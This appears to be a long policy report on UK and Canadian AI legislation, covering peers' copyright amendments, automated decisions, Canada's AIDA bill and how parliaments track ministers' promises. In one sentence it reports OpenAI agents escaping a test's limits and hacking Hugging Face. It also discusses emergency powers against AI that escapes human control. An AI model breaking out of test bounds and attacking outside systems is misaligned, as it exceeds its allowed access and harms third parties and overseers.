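Companies train generative AI models on billions of pieces of text, images and music, many of them under copyright. Copyright owners can normally charge for copying, so they and the companies disagree about whether training needs a licence. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the four options in the consultation it opened in December 2024: leave the law alone, require a licence in all cases, let developers copy works for training without one, or let them do so unless the owner had opted out. Ministers preferred the last option, combined with rules on transparency.

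The data bill was already in the Lords. It had begun as a Conservative bill, according to Computing's *Government passes Data Bill after long legislative battle* (2025), and dealt with data protection and data sharing. Members had no AI bill to amend. Labour had promised AI legislation in its manifesto, but by June 2025 Viscount Camrose, who spoke for the Conservatives, was complaining that the planned bill would be at least a year late.

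Baroness Kidron, the crossbencher behind the children's design code, therefore used the data bill. Peers passed her first set of amendments on 28 January 2025. One of them, printed in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), would have required the Information Commissioner to report on how well the office enforced the new duties, so the data protection regulator would have enforced part of copyright law. The Commons removed the amendments. In May she tried again with Amendment 49B, which used the bill's own terms, treating an AI company as a "trader" and the details of its training material as "business data". It relied on enforcement powers already in the bill.

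### The arguments

The creative industries argued that AI companies train models on their work without paying for it, and that the models then compete with that work. They thought an opt-out would be impractical. Many also saw disclosure as the first step to enforcing any right, because authors cannot ask for a licence fee or sue if they cannot find out whether a company used their books. Kidron said that artists were losing control of their work to AI companies without payment, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Parliamentary ping-pong on DUAB continues*.

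AI developers wanted exceptions to copyright, saying these would support innovation. Some disliked the government's preferred option too, because they thought it was stricter than the rules in other countries. Technology companies accepted transparency in principle but wanted high-level commitments led by industry.

Developers can also train a model in a country with looser rules and then offer it in Britain. To address this, Kidron's amendment 49B would have required companies with a significant number of British users to disclose their training material, wherever they had trained the model.

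Ministers mainly objected to the timing. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the Lords minister, said the government had to analyse 11,500 consultation responses before it proposed any law, and that the bill did not weaken copyright in any way. Her point about consultation was reasonable, but it was a weaker objection to Kidron's second version in May, which gave ministers until six months after their own report to lay draft regulations. That version would have committed ministers to a disclosure rule but left them a good deal of time to work out its content.

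### Five defeats

The Lords figures come from UK Parliament, and the Commons figures come from two pages on Beyond the Vote, a website that records divisions (Beyond the Vote, 2025; Beyond the Vote, *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F*, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | What peers voted for | Lords vote | What MPs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Kidron's first amendments, with a role for the Information Commissioner | 145–126 | Removed them |
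| 12 May | Amendment 49B: draft regulations on disclosure within 12 months of the Act | 272–125 | Rejected it |
| 19 May | Amendment 49D: draft regulations within six months of the government's copyright report | 289–118 | Rejected it on 22 May, 195–124 |
| 2 June | Amendment 49F: a ministerial statement within three months of that report, and a draft bill | 242–116 | Rejected it on 3 June, 317–185 |
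| 4 June | Amendment 49F again | 221–116 | Refused it again on 10 June, but sent back the government's own clauses on reporting |

Each new version required less. Suppose Nadia, a novelist, suspects that a company trained its chatbot on her books. Under 49B, the company would have had to give her a way to identify every work of hers it had used, and to name the bots it sent to collect material from websites. The text of 49D, published by UK Parliament, required only "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" from which she could work this out, and let ministers choose whether to include penalties. Under 49F, she would have received no such information, only a minister's opinion on the scale of infringement and a draft bill that Parliament might not pass.

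The parties had swapped sides since the 2024 election. As Conservative ministers, Lord Davies of Gower, Baroness Vere, Lord Parkinson and Baroness Williams had resisted peers' amendments, but all four voted for 49B, according to UK Parliament. Lord Tunnicliffe, who had pressed Davies and Vere for firmer duties on automated vehicles and aviation, voted against it with the Labour government. Only seven Labour peers rebelled on 12 May, but 18 did a week later.

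Peers put the whole bill at risk by insisting on 49F on 4 June. Another flat refusal from MPs would normally have meant that the bill failed, and the Parliament Acts do not cover bills that start in the Lords. Ministers warned that the bill might fail, along with its improved access to data for bereaved parents, a cause Kidron had championed. Peers replied that only the government could choose to abandon it (ODI's *Parliamentary ping-pong gets serious*). The ODI, which campaigns for open data, counted 14 bills since 1997 that had started in the Lords and needed three or more rounds between the Houses, two of which had reached five.

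On 10 June MPs offered the same clauses that Jones had put to the Lords on 4 June, so peers gained no new wording from their fifth victory. Peers accepted the clauses the next day.

### What peers got

Before the May votes ended, the bill required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, both within 12 months. The final clauses cut the deadline to nine months. They also required the report to cover enforcement and AI systems developed abroad, and the government to publish a progress statement within six months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Bill requiring inquiry into use of copyright works*.

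Jones added assurances that are not in the Act. On 11 June, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), she promised copyright holders "as much protection as possible via transparency, enforcement and remuneration", and said the report would contain proposals to put this in place. She also expected any comprehensive AI bill to deal with the creative industries, though none had been published.

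Lord Forsyth, a Conservative, asked why ministers would not even take a power to act later, even if they never used it. Jones answered that their existing powers were sufficient to make regulations once the work was finished. If she was right, ministers could have required disclosure at any time since without a new Act. In March 2026, however, the government referred to "any future potential legislation" when writing about transparency.

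### On time, and without a bill

The Act became law on 19 June 2025, so the progress statement was due by 18 December and the report and impact assessment by 18 March 2026. The government published the statement on 15 December, according to DLA Piper (2026), and the other two documents on the last permitted day.

Section 136, in the part of the Act headed *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, required the government to "make proposals" on five subjects.

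| Subject in section 136 | What the government proposed in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Technical tools that control the use of works | Keep the need for regulation under review and support best practice |
| The effect of copyright on developers' access to data | Gather more evidence and consider other approaches |
| Disclosure by developers | Monitor other countries' rules and work with industry on best practice |
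| Licences | Do not intervene at this stage, and monitor the market |
| Enforcement | Look for barriers, and consider oversight by a regulator if legislation comes |

These are proposals in the ordinary sense, and the Act did not require a proposal to be for a law. Anyone can check whether ministers published the report on time, but the wording of section 136 gave peers no grounds to object that the report's contents were thin. Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, wrote that the government had "essentially binned all of its options" and chosen to wait for developments in litigation, the economy and other countries.

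The government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option, which was the change the creative industries most wanted. Most respondents to the consultation had rejected it, many of them using template letters from campaign groups, though officials read every response. The consultation closed in February 2025, before the May votes, so the government might well have dropped the option without Kidron's amendments. Peers can claim more credit for the deadlines, the list of subjects and the impact assessment, which Jones counted among the government's concessions.

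The impact assessment gave only illustrative costs and benefits and listed gaps in the evidence, according to the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers said in the report that they could not tell how far a change in copyright law would bring AI investment to Britain, and that they would not reform the law until they were confident the change would work. Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State, had received a report from the Lords Communications and Digital Committee less than two weeks earlier and promised only to consider it carefully.

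The government's most definite proposal to change the law was to remove copyright protection from works that a computer generates without a human author, a subject that section 136 did not cover. British copyright has protected these works since 1988. The government also offered to explore a new right over digital replicas, which are realistic AI copies of a person's face or voice.

Jones's assurance about protection for copyright holders is harder to judge than the statutory duties. The report covered transparency and enforcement, and the government agreed that disclosure helps creators to assert their rights. But best practice that a company can ignore falls well short of "as much protection as possible", and Nadia still cannot find out whether a company used her books. The fairest verdict is that the promise was kept in altered form.

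### The promises made in March 2026

When the report was published, ministers made further soft commitments. They planned to consult on digital replicas in summer 2026, to set up a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report due that autumn, and to review how creators can control their work online.

On 27 August the government replied to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. It said ministers were still considering what role transparency could play, including a statutory duty. If the peers' amendment 49D had become law, draft regulations would have been due three weeks after that reply.

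In October Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister in the culture department to ask which department was now responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). The government had reorganised its departments since publishing the report. The business and science department had answered Phelan's petition, and the AI minister now worked in the Cabinet Office. Dinenage also asked when the overdue consultation on digital replicas would open.

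The consultation had still not opened on 30 November, when Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other actors published a letter calling for "personality rights" over their appearance and voice. The culture department said it would begin before the end of the year, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). Even then, it would begin later than promised.

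Ministers have not published a bill on AI and copyright, and the courts may clarify part of the law first. In November 2026 the photo agency Getty Images asked the Court of Appeal to find that Stability AI, which makes an image generator, had infringed its copyright (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). But Getty dropped many of its most interesting claims at trial, so the appeal will leave much undecided.

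### A refused loan

The clauses on automated decisions got far less attention. Article 22 of the GDPR had banned such decisions with only a few exceptions. The clauses replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow them if the organisation provides safeguards. The change applies from 5 February 2026 and does not cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026).

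Suppose Omar applies online for a £5,000 loan and the bank's software refuses him. Under the old rule, the bank needed his explicit consent, a law that authorised the decision, or a good argument that it had to decide this way to make a contract with him. Under the new rule it needs none of these and can rely on other legal grounds for using his data, such as its own legitimate interests. It must tell Omar about the decision and let him put his case, challenge the result and have a person review it. The old restrictions survive mainly for sensitive data, so the bank could not freely let software judge him on his medical history.

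A lender could often meet the old test, so Omar may notice little difference. The change probably matters more to someone whose job application is screened out by software, because an employer would have found it harder to argue that nobody could read the applications. The law used to require the organisation to justify automation in advance, but now relies more on the person to object afterwards, which is hard to do if they do not know what happened. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) warned that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and that gaps in the law leave some of them without redress.

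All these safeguards depend on whether a person took part in the decision. Article 22A treats a decision as automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", the test Brendan O'Hara proposed in 2018. The bank therefore cannot avoid a review by having an employee approve every refusal without reading it.

Opposition members wanted the Act to say what "meaningful" requires, such as a reviewer with the competence and authority to change the result. When the Commons committee debated the safeguards on 4 March 2025, Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, saw "a lot of opportunity" in automated decisions but insisted that protections be in place (Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Chris Bryant contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025)). The Act has no such definition, but it requires organisations to consider how far they relied on profiling and lets ministers make regulations on what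 counts as meaningful.

The members' concern was practical. In spring 2026 the ICO reported significant gaps in how employers followed the rules on automated recruitment, including in their claims to use human review, according to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*.

### The promised code

Ministers promised that the ICO would write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The 2025 Act gave them a general power to order such codes, which they used in regulations made on 16 April 2026, laid before Parliament on 21 April and in force from 12 May (Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026)). The code must cover good practice in using personal data to develop and run AI and automated decision systems, and include guidance on children's data.

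The regulations did not need a vote. The two committees that check delegated legislation considered them on 19 and 20 May, a week after they had taken effect, according to UK Parliament's *Data Protection Act 2018 (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ian Murray, then the minister for data, had told the Commons science committee that the code would not be binding and that the ICO would have discretion over its content (Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026)). Like the children's code, the code will matter mainly because the ICO must take it into account when enforcing the law.

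The ICO does not appear to have published a draft of the code by early December 2026. It did publish draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March, but this is a separate document without the same status as the code (Stevens & Bolton, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, 2026). On 8 October it asked for evidence on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking or buying on someone's behalf. It will use the answers to help write the code (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

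Ministers have therefore kept their promise to order a code. The code is not yet due, since in February the ICO had still given no exact date for it (Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*). Meanwhile, banks and employers have been able to use the looser rule since February. If the bank says an employee approved the refusal, and Omar wants to argue that the employee only clicked a button, he can point to the words "meaningful human involvement" and to draft guidance that the ICO published nearly two months after the rule changed.

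## Bills on AI itself in Canada and the United Kingdom

The six Acts regulate AI indirectly, through rules on things such as cars, websites and personal data. Canada's government tried to regulate AI directly, but a parliamentary committee found that ministers had not decided what the law would cover. In 2024 the British government promised a law on the most powerful AI models, but it has not published one.

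### An undefined term

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was one part of Bill C-27, which Canada's Liberal government introduced in June 2022. The rest of the bill would have rewritten the country's privacy law. AIDA's main duties concerned "high-impact" AI systems. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, a specialist in AI governance later told MPs that companies would have to identify and reduce risks, keep records, manage their data and publish some information, under mostly light oversight.

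The bill did not say which systems were high-impact, leaving the criteria to regulations that the government would write after it became law. A Toronto firm selling software that ranks job applicants could not have learned from the bill whether any of these duties applied to it. MPs could not easily judge whether the duties were too heavy or too light, because they did not know who would bear them. Regulations under the Online Safety Act decide only which services have extra duties, but AIDA's regulations would have decided who had the main ones.

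### Amendments without a text

The House of Commons sent the bill to its industry committee in April 2023, and hearings opened on 26 September (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2023). François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, appeared first and announced that the government would amend its own bill. One amendment would "define classes of systems that would typically be considered high-impact".

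Champagne had not brought the wording of the amendments. Bernard Généreux, a Conservative MP, complained that they would "essentially define the bill" and that members had no copy (transcript on openparliament.ca). Champagne promised to do his best to provide an outline, perhaps in a letter. The law professor Michael Geist (2023) wrote the next day that officials had yet to draft the amendments and planned to release the text only when the committee began going through the bill clause by clause. By then all the outside witnesses, dozens of people, would have given evidence on a bill that the government had already decided to change.

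On 28 September, opposition MPs stopped the hearing just after the Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, read his opening remarks. They passed a motion demanding the proposed amendments by the following week, according to Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023). They could do this because the Liberals had no majority in the House and the opposition could outvote them on the committee. The motion would probably have failed on a British public bill committee with a government majority.

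Champagne sent an overview on 3 October. It included almost two pages on high-impact systems, which one MP called "general descriptions", according to the record of the House of Commons of Canada. According to the same committee's proceedings, a member held back a formal complaint that the minister had breached the committee's privileges and offered a compromise motion instead. On 17 October the committee asked for the full text of the privacy amendments but agreed to wait for the AIDA text until its hearings turned to AI. Champagne supplied the AIDA text on 28 November, with his reasons for each change, in a letter that also sets out this sequence (Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, 2023).

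Champagne had promised only an outline, which he delivered within a week, but the committee also received the legal wording before it started its AI hearings. The new list included the use of AI in employment, so the Toronto firm could at last see that the government meant to cover it. The committee did not cause the change of policy, because Champagne had already decided to define the term before the first hearing. Mondaq's *Legislative update* says he was responding to the concerns of parliamentarians and others affected by the bill. But the MPs did make him show his drafting early enough for witnesses to criticise it.

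### What witnesses wanted

The Canadian Chamber of Commerce told the committee that it was still analysing the government's eight amendments. The Chamber wanted clearer definitions throughout the bill and closer agreement with provincial and international standards, according to openparliament.ca.

Several witnesses also complained that the industry department had not held a public consultation before introducing AIDA. In an open letter held by Canada Commons, critics argued that the department should not be the sole regulator of AI, because its job is to help the industry grow. They also objected to the complete exemption for technology controlled by national security agencies. The Hill Times reported that civil liberties groups welcomed Champagne's amendments but still wanted AIDA "withdrawn, reworked, and reintroduced" as a separate bill.

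A better definition of "high-impact" would not have answered these objections. The industry department would still have both promoted and regulated AI, and consulting people on amendments is a poor substitute for asking them whether the bill has the right aims.

The bill was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ends a session and its unfinished government bills, so Champagne's promise to define the term lapsed. The missing text caused about two months of delay, which does not explain why the committee had not finished more than a year later. Tying AI to a long and contested privacy bill probably did more damage, because the committee dealt with privacy first.

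Canada does not appear to have passed a replacement. It has a voluntary code for generative AI, which Champagne launched the same week as his first appearance, and an AI safety institute that opened in November 2024. Neither can compel companies to act. In 2025 a new government appointed the country's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said he would put less emphasis on regulation. The industry committee has since resumed asking experts what a law should contain.

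### The British promise

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, in a sentence quoted in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. The government has legislated on deepfakes.

In July 2024, the new Labour government was already more cautious about regulating the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws at the start of a session, said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to Edwards and Bond in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The speech contained more than 35 bills, but none of them would regulate these models, Coulter reported in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*. Later that year Peter Kyle, then the technology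 secretary, said he would "shortly" launch a consultation.

Kyle first had in mind a narrow bill requiring companies to submit large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, for evaluation, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. In June 2025 he put it off in favour of a wider bill on subjects including safety and copyright, which would not be ready before the next King's Speech. Widening the bill tied a fairly small measure on testing to the copyright dispute that had just delayed the data bill for months.

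In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told an inquiry that autumn that the consultation had reportedly slipped into the new year. The witness added that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would leave out systems already in use. On 3 December 2025 Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle, told the Commons science committee not to expect a general AI bill in the next session either. Hersey (2025) reported in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* that Kendall preferred specific laws, such as those protecting children online.

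The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, announced 37 bills, according to Osborne Clarke, but no AI bill. Ministers instead put AI measures into bills on other subjects. DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026) lists new rules for police facial recognition and powers to let companies test products, including AI, in controlled conditions. The consultation Kyle promised "shortly" does not appear to have opened by December 2026.

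The delay also annoyed people who wanted little regulation. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, a speaker who praised the last Conservative government's record complained that ministers had left companies "in a state of flux" while they had to prepare for possibly heavy-handed rules (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, the Conservative who had pressed for accessible self-driving vehicles, introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023. It would have created an AI authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them. It was a private member's bill, introduced by a member who is not a minister, and such bills rarely become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed because of the election soon after. Holmes introduced it again in the next session,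 and it was still before the Lords when campaigners cited it in evidence to the human rights committee, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26 Alert Sample* shows. That session ended in spring 2026 without the bill becoming law.

In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, Holmes was still calling for an AI bill covering every sector. Another peer wanted a committee of both Houses to take evidence on the proposals first. The peer had sat on the joint committee that examined the draft Communications Act 2003 and called it "one of the great experiences of my life", according to Parallel Parliament. Such a committee would also have suited Canada, because its members would have noticed the empty definition of "high-impact" in the draft bill, before the House approved the bill in principle and the minister had to repair the definition in public.

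### Questions in place of clauses

Canadian MPs could point to a gap in the AI bill and demand wording to fill it, while British members had no bill to examine and asked ministers why there was none.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which regulators could block an AI system that carried serious risks. He cited only the conditions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act, and said most regulators check compliance after a product is released. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked about a review of regulatory gaps that MPs had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen "a single look" at gaps across AI. His department had looked at harms one at a time, and he gave chatbots as an example of a gap it had found (transcript, *Human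 Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Peers had raised that gap with Lord Parkinson nearly three years earlier.

On 8 July, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Narayan gave his fullest reasons for waiting. He based them on the work of the AI Security Institute, a government body of technical experts that tests new models, usually before companies release them. No law obliges companies to cooperate, but Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the United States to get early access to the leading models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained such access by law. Britain had it "as a result of capability, not statute", and he asked why anyone would abandon a method that worked. He did not rule out a law at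 some point.

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, replied that the access was less complete than it sounded. He said the institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had only interim results from a shortened test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed this and offered the committee more detail. When Maynard asked whether the government could stop a release, Narayan conceded that it could not. He added that it also could not stop capable Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, so the country had to become more resilient.

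Narayan was right that a British law could not recall a model that people around the world had already downloaded. That is a good reason to strengthen hospitals and power companies against attack, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI should have to show its test results. He also pointed out that nobody else had secured access by law, but this mainly shows that other countries have not tried. Voluntary access can also fail. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, mentioned that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in the preceding weeks.

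That month several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### AI in the cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services to protect their computer systems, became the main bill for amendments on advanced AI. In the Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled a clause, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, that would give ministers powers over data centres and AI models in an emergency. Ministers could use them, for example, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had helped to compromise an important network. Kelly (2026) reported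 in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that peers were still asking for emergency powers of this kind in September.

Baroness Kidron used a probing amendment, as she had done with chatbots, to find out whether the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* already covered language models and AI agents. The amendment would have added "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill regulates.

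On 12 October the government said it would explore ways to strengthen the bill against AI risks, including systems that escape human control. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised to work through the detail "with parliamentarians", technical experts and the organisations affected. The government tabled its amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment should help ministers learn how AI security incidents happen, with regulations and consultation to follow.

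Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly. If an energy company relies on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it operates. Ministers could then inspect the developer, make it test its models and penalise it for refusing. Smith, who was worried about losing access to American models, also complained that the clause had arrived at the last stage for substantial changes, leaving perhaps one day of debate.

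That complaint is fair regardless of the policy's merits. Champagne announced his changes too late for the first witnesses to address, but the Canadian committee could still question later witnesses about them. The British clause came after committee stage in both Houses. It also leaves the detail to regulations, as AIDA did, so the promise to work through that detail with parliamentarians does not have to be kept yet. The bill had not passed by the end of November.

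### Whether a law would cost Britain access

By then two select committees had told the government to legislate. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator, with a ban on the most dangerous uses. It wanted to make the developers who can prevent harm responsible for it, because they now pass much of their liability to the businesses that use their systems. Ministers had two months to reply. They made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

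Byrne's committee responded more directly to Narayan's case for waiting. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will hand over models or report incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee listed ten gaps in the law, including the lack of any power to halt a release and weak protection for whistleblowers, and recommended that developers have a statutory duty to prevent harm.

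Narayan had meanwhile sent mixed signals. At Labour's conference in the autumn he said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the owners, which is not a ban, and copyright has nothing to do with whether a model is dangerous. On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but nobody can hold him to that because the minister decides what is necessary.

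Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he will chair a Cabinet committee on AI and hopes to reach an international agreement while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He did not announce an AI bill.

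On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a UK AI law. He told the BBC that no country could pass such a law alone, and that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it tried. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could*. Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

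Some evidence supports Reynolds's fear. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU, which has an AI Act. But the gap between Britain and the EU is only four percentage points, and other European rules may explain part of it. Britain had its delays without any law on frontier AI. The figures do not show what companies would do if Britain alone required testing before release, and its market might be too small to persuade them to comply.

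Reynolds's argument is also hard to reconcile with the cyber security bill. If Smith has read the October clause correctly, ministers are already seeking the power to make foreign developers test their models, at least when essential services depend on them.

The government still has time to keep its manifesto promise, because the next election need not take place until 2029. But Kyle first planned to make companies submit their models for evaluation, and Reynolds has now ruled out a legal requirement for independent testing.

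## How parliaments check whether ministers keep their promises

Once a bill becomes law, only political pressure can enforce a soft commitment, and the member who obtained it usually has to follow it up. Nobody at Westminster appears to keep a full register of what ministers promise as bills pass through Parliament. Bill teams keep daily lists, but these are for the department's own use.

### Reviews after three to five years

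Westminster's main routine check on how an Act has worked is post-legislative scrutiny. In 2004 the Lords Constitution Committee proposed doing this systematically, and the Law Commission endorsed the idea, according to the foreword to a study by the political scientist Tom Caygill. In 2008 the government agreed that departments should review Acts three to five years after they became law. PSA Parliaments' *Making the law count* (2023) describes how the department sends its findings in a memorandum to the Commons select committee that covers its work, and the committee can then investigate further.

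The memorandum is the department's own preliminary assessment of the Act. It does not have to cover what ministers promised while the bill was in Parliament, and officials have little reason to bring up a promise their minister has dropped.

Many Acts never get a memorandum. In 2023 the government told peers that it had published two reviews in 2010–15, nine in 2016–20 and two between January 2020 and June 2023, according to Parallel Parliament. These figures may be incomplete, because the government said in an earlier answer, also on Parallel Parliament, that it held no central record. A department and its select committee can agree to skip a review, for example if Parliament has already repealed the Act, but other reviews are missed without such an agreement. The Hansard Society's *Did you get the memo* criticised ministers for appointing an outside panel on judicial review, the process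 by which courts check government decisions, when a 2015 Act on the subject had not been through post-legislative scrutiny.

Some departments plan their reviews of Acts in advance. In April 2025 the environment department, Defra, sent its select committee a timetable, which Beyond the Vote (2025) summarises. Defra expected to send a memorandum on the Environment Act 2021 in 2026. It postponed the one on the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 until late 2028 at the earliest, because the Act would not be fully in force until late 2025. It considered three other Acts too limited or too dated to be worth reviewing.

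Timing reviews from the date an Act takes effect would suit laws on new technology. The usual period for reviewing the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 ended in 2023, before the government had listed any vehicle under it. The period for the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 opens in May 2027, before the full system is due to start. A later review would have more to examine, but the ministers who made the promises would probably have left office.

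Even reviews required by law often arrive late. Regulations with significant effects generally need a statutory review within five years, yet fewer than 40 per cent get one by the deadline, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Defra improves performance on post implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (2025). In March 2023 an environmental watchdog found at least 80 missing reviews and singled out Defra for a backlog of 56. Thérèse Coffey, then the Environment Secretary, promised in Parliament to tackle the problem, and anyone could check her progress against the watchdog's count. Defra's record has since improved.

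### Members and committees who chase promises

Members otherwise depend on written questions, letters and their own memories. Reorganised departments make this harder, as Caroline Dinenage found over AI and copyright. Elections and reshuffles do too, because a new minister does not have to adopt a predecessor's soft commitment. John Hayes kept his 2017 promise to reconsider the wording on car software despite a general election, and it probably helped that he was still the minister afterwards. Peers can pursue a promise for years more easily than MPs, as Baroness Kidron has done, because they do not lose their seats at elections.

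Two committees that examine delegated legislation also obtain promises from government. One is the Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee. Local Government Lawyer's *Government undertakes to provide better explanations of proposed laws* reports that in 2023, after two years of complaints from the committee about poor explanatory documents, the government agreed to set up a short-term steering group and raise the subject with ministers that September. The committee publicised this promise but does not appear to publish a running list of the promises it has won.

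The second, the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, counts drafting defects by department. Its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*, published in April 2026, drew attention to 138 of the 1,324 instruments the committee had examined that session. The government had already told the committee that departments would review their quality checks, and the committee asked to see the results.

The Scottish Parliament has the nearest thing in the UK to a register of ministers' promises. Each quarter, its Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee (2026) lists the commitments that the Scottish Government has made to the committee, those the government has met, and those still outstanding. Most concern corrections to regulations. For example, the government met one by fixing a typing error in rules on salmon conservation.

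A list of commitments can still help a committee notice a problem at the right time. In June 2025 officials told the Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee that the government had apparently not resolved a clash between two measures that each added a paragraph 32AAA to the same Act. The bill concerned had already completed its second stage, so the officials suggested writing to the government for an update.

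### India's assurances

Each House of India's Parliament has a committee, with no ministers on it, that follows up ministers' promises. The Lok Sabha Committee on Government Assurances' *Review of Pending Assurances Pertaining to the Ministry of Consumer Affairs* (2026) sets out the rules. An "assurance" is an undertaking, given in answer to a question or during a debate, including a debate on a bill, that requires the government to do something further and report back.

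If a minister tells the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, that rules for delivery robots are "under consideration", the statement typically counts as an assurance, according to The News Minute's *Unfulfilled promises* (2025). The member who asked does not have to do anything more. The Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs finds the statement in the record and sends it to the responsible department, normally within 20 working days. The department has a week to argue that it should not be listed as an assurance. Otherwise, the department must fulfil it within three months of the debate, or ask the committee for more time and give reasons.

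To close the entry, the department submits an implementation report that its minister has approved. The Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs lays the report before the House and sends a copy to the member. The committee can summon officials, reject the report as inadequate or treat the promise as only partly fulfilled. A department that wants to abandon a promise must ask the committee to drop it. The Lok Sabha committee has refused to accept long delay alone as a reason, according to Factly's *Committee refuses to drop important assurances*.

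Assurances also carry over after a general election, when the new committee reviews those still pending and recommends which to keep. At Westminster, the equivalent would have been a committee reviewing Conservative ministers' promises after the 2024 election and asking Labour ministers what they intended to do about each.

The Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs' *Annual Report 2025-26* gives the position at the end of 2025 for promises made since 2008.

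| | Lok Sabha | Rajya Sabha (upper house) |
|---|---|---|
| Assurances recorded | 18,484 | 11,482 |
| Fulfilled | 16,005 | 8,832 |
| Dropped | 1,394 | 884 |
| Removed as not being assurances | 375 | 1,209 |
| Pending | 710 | 557 |

(The ministry prints 559 for the last figure, but its yearly figures add up to 557.)

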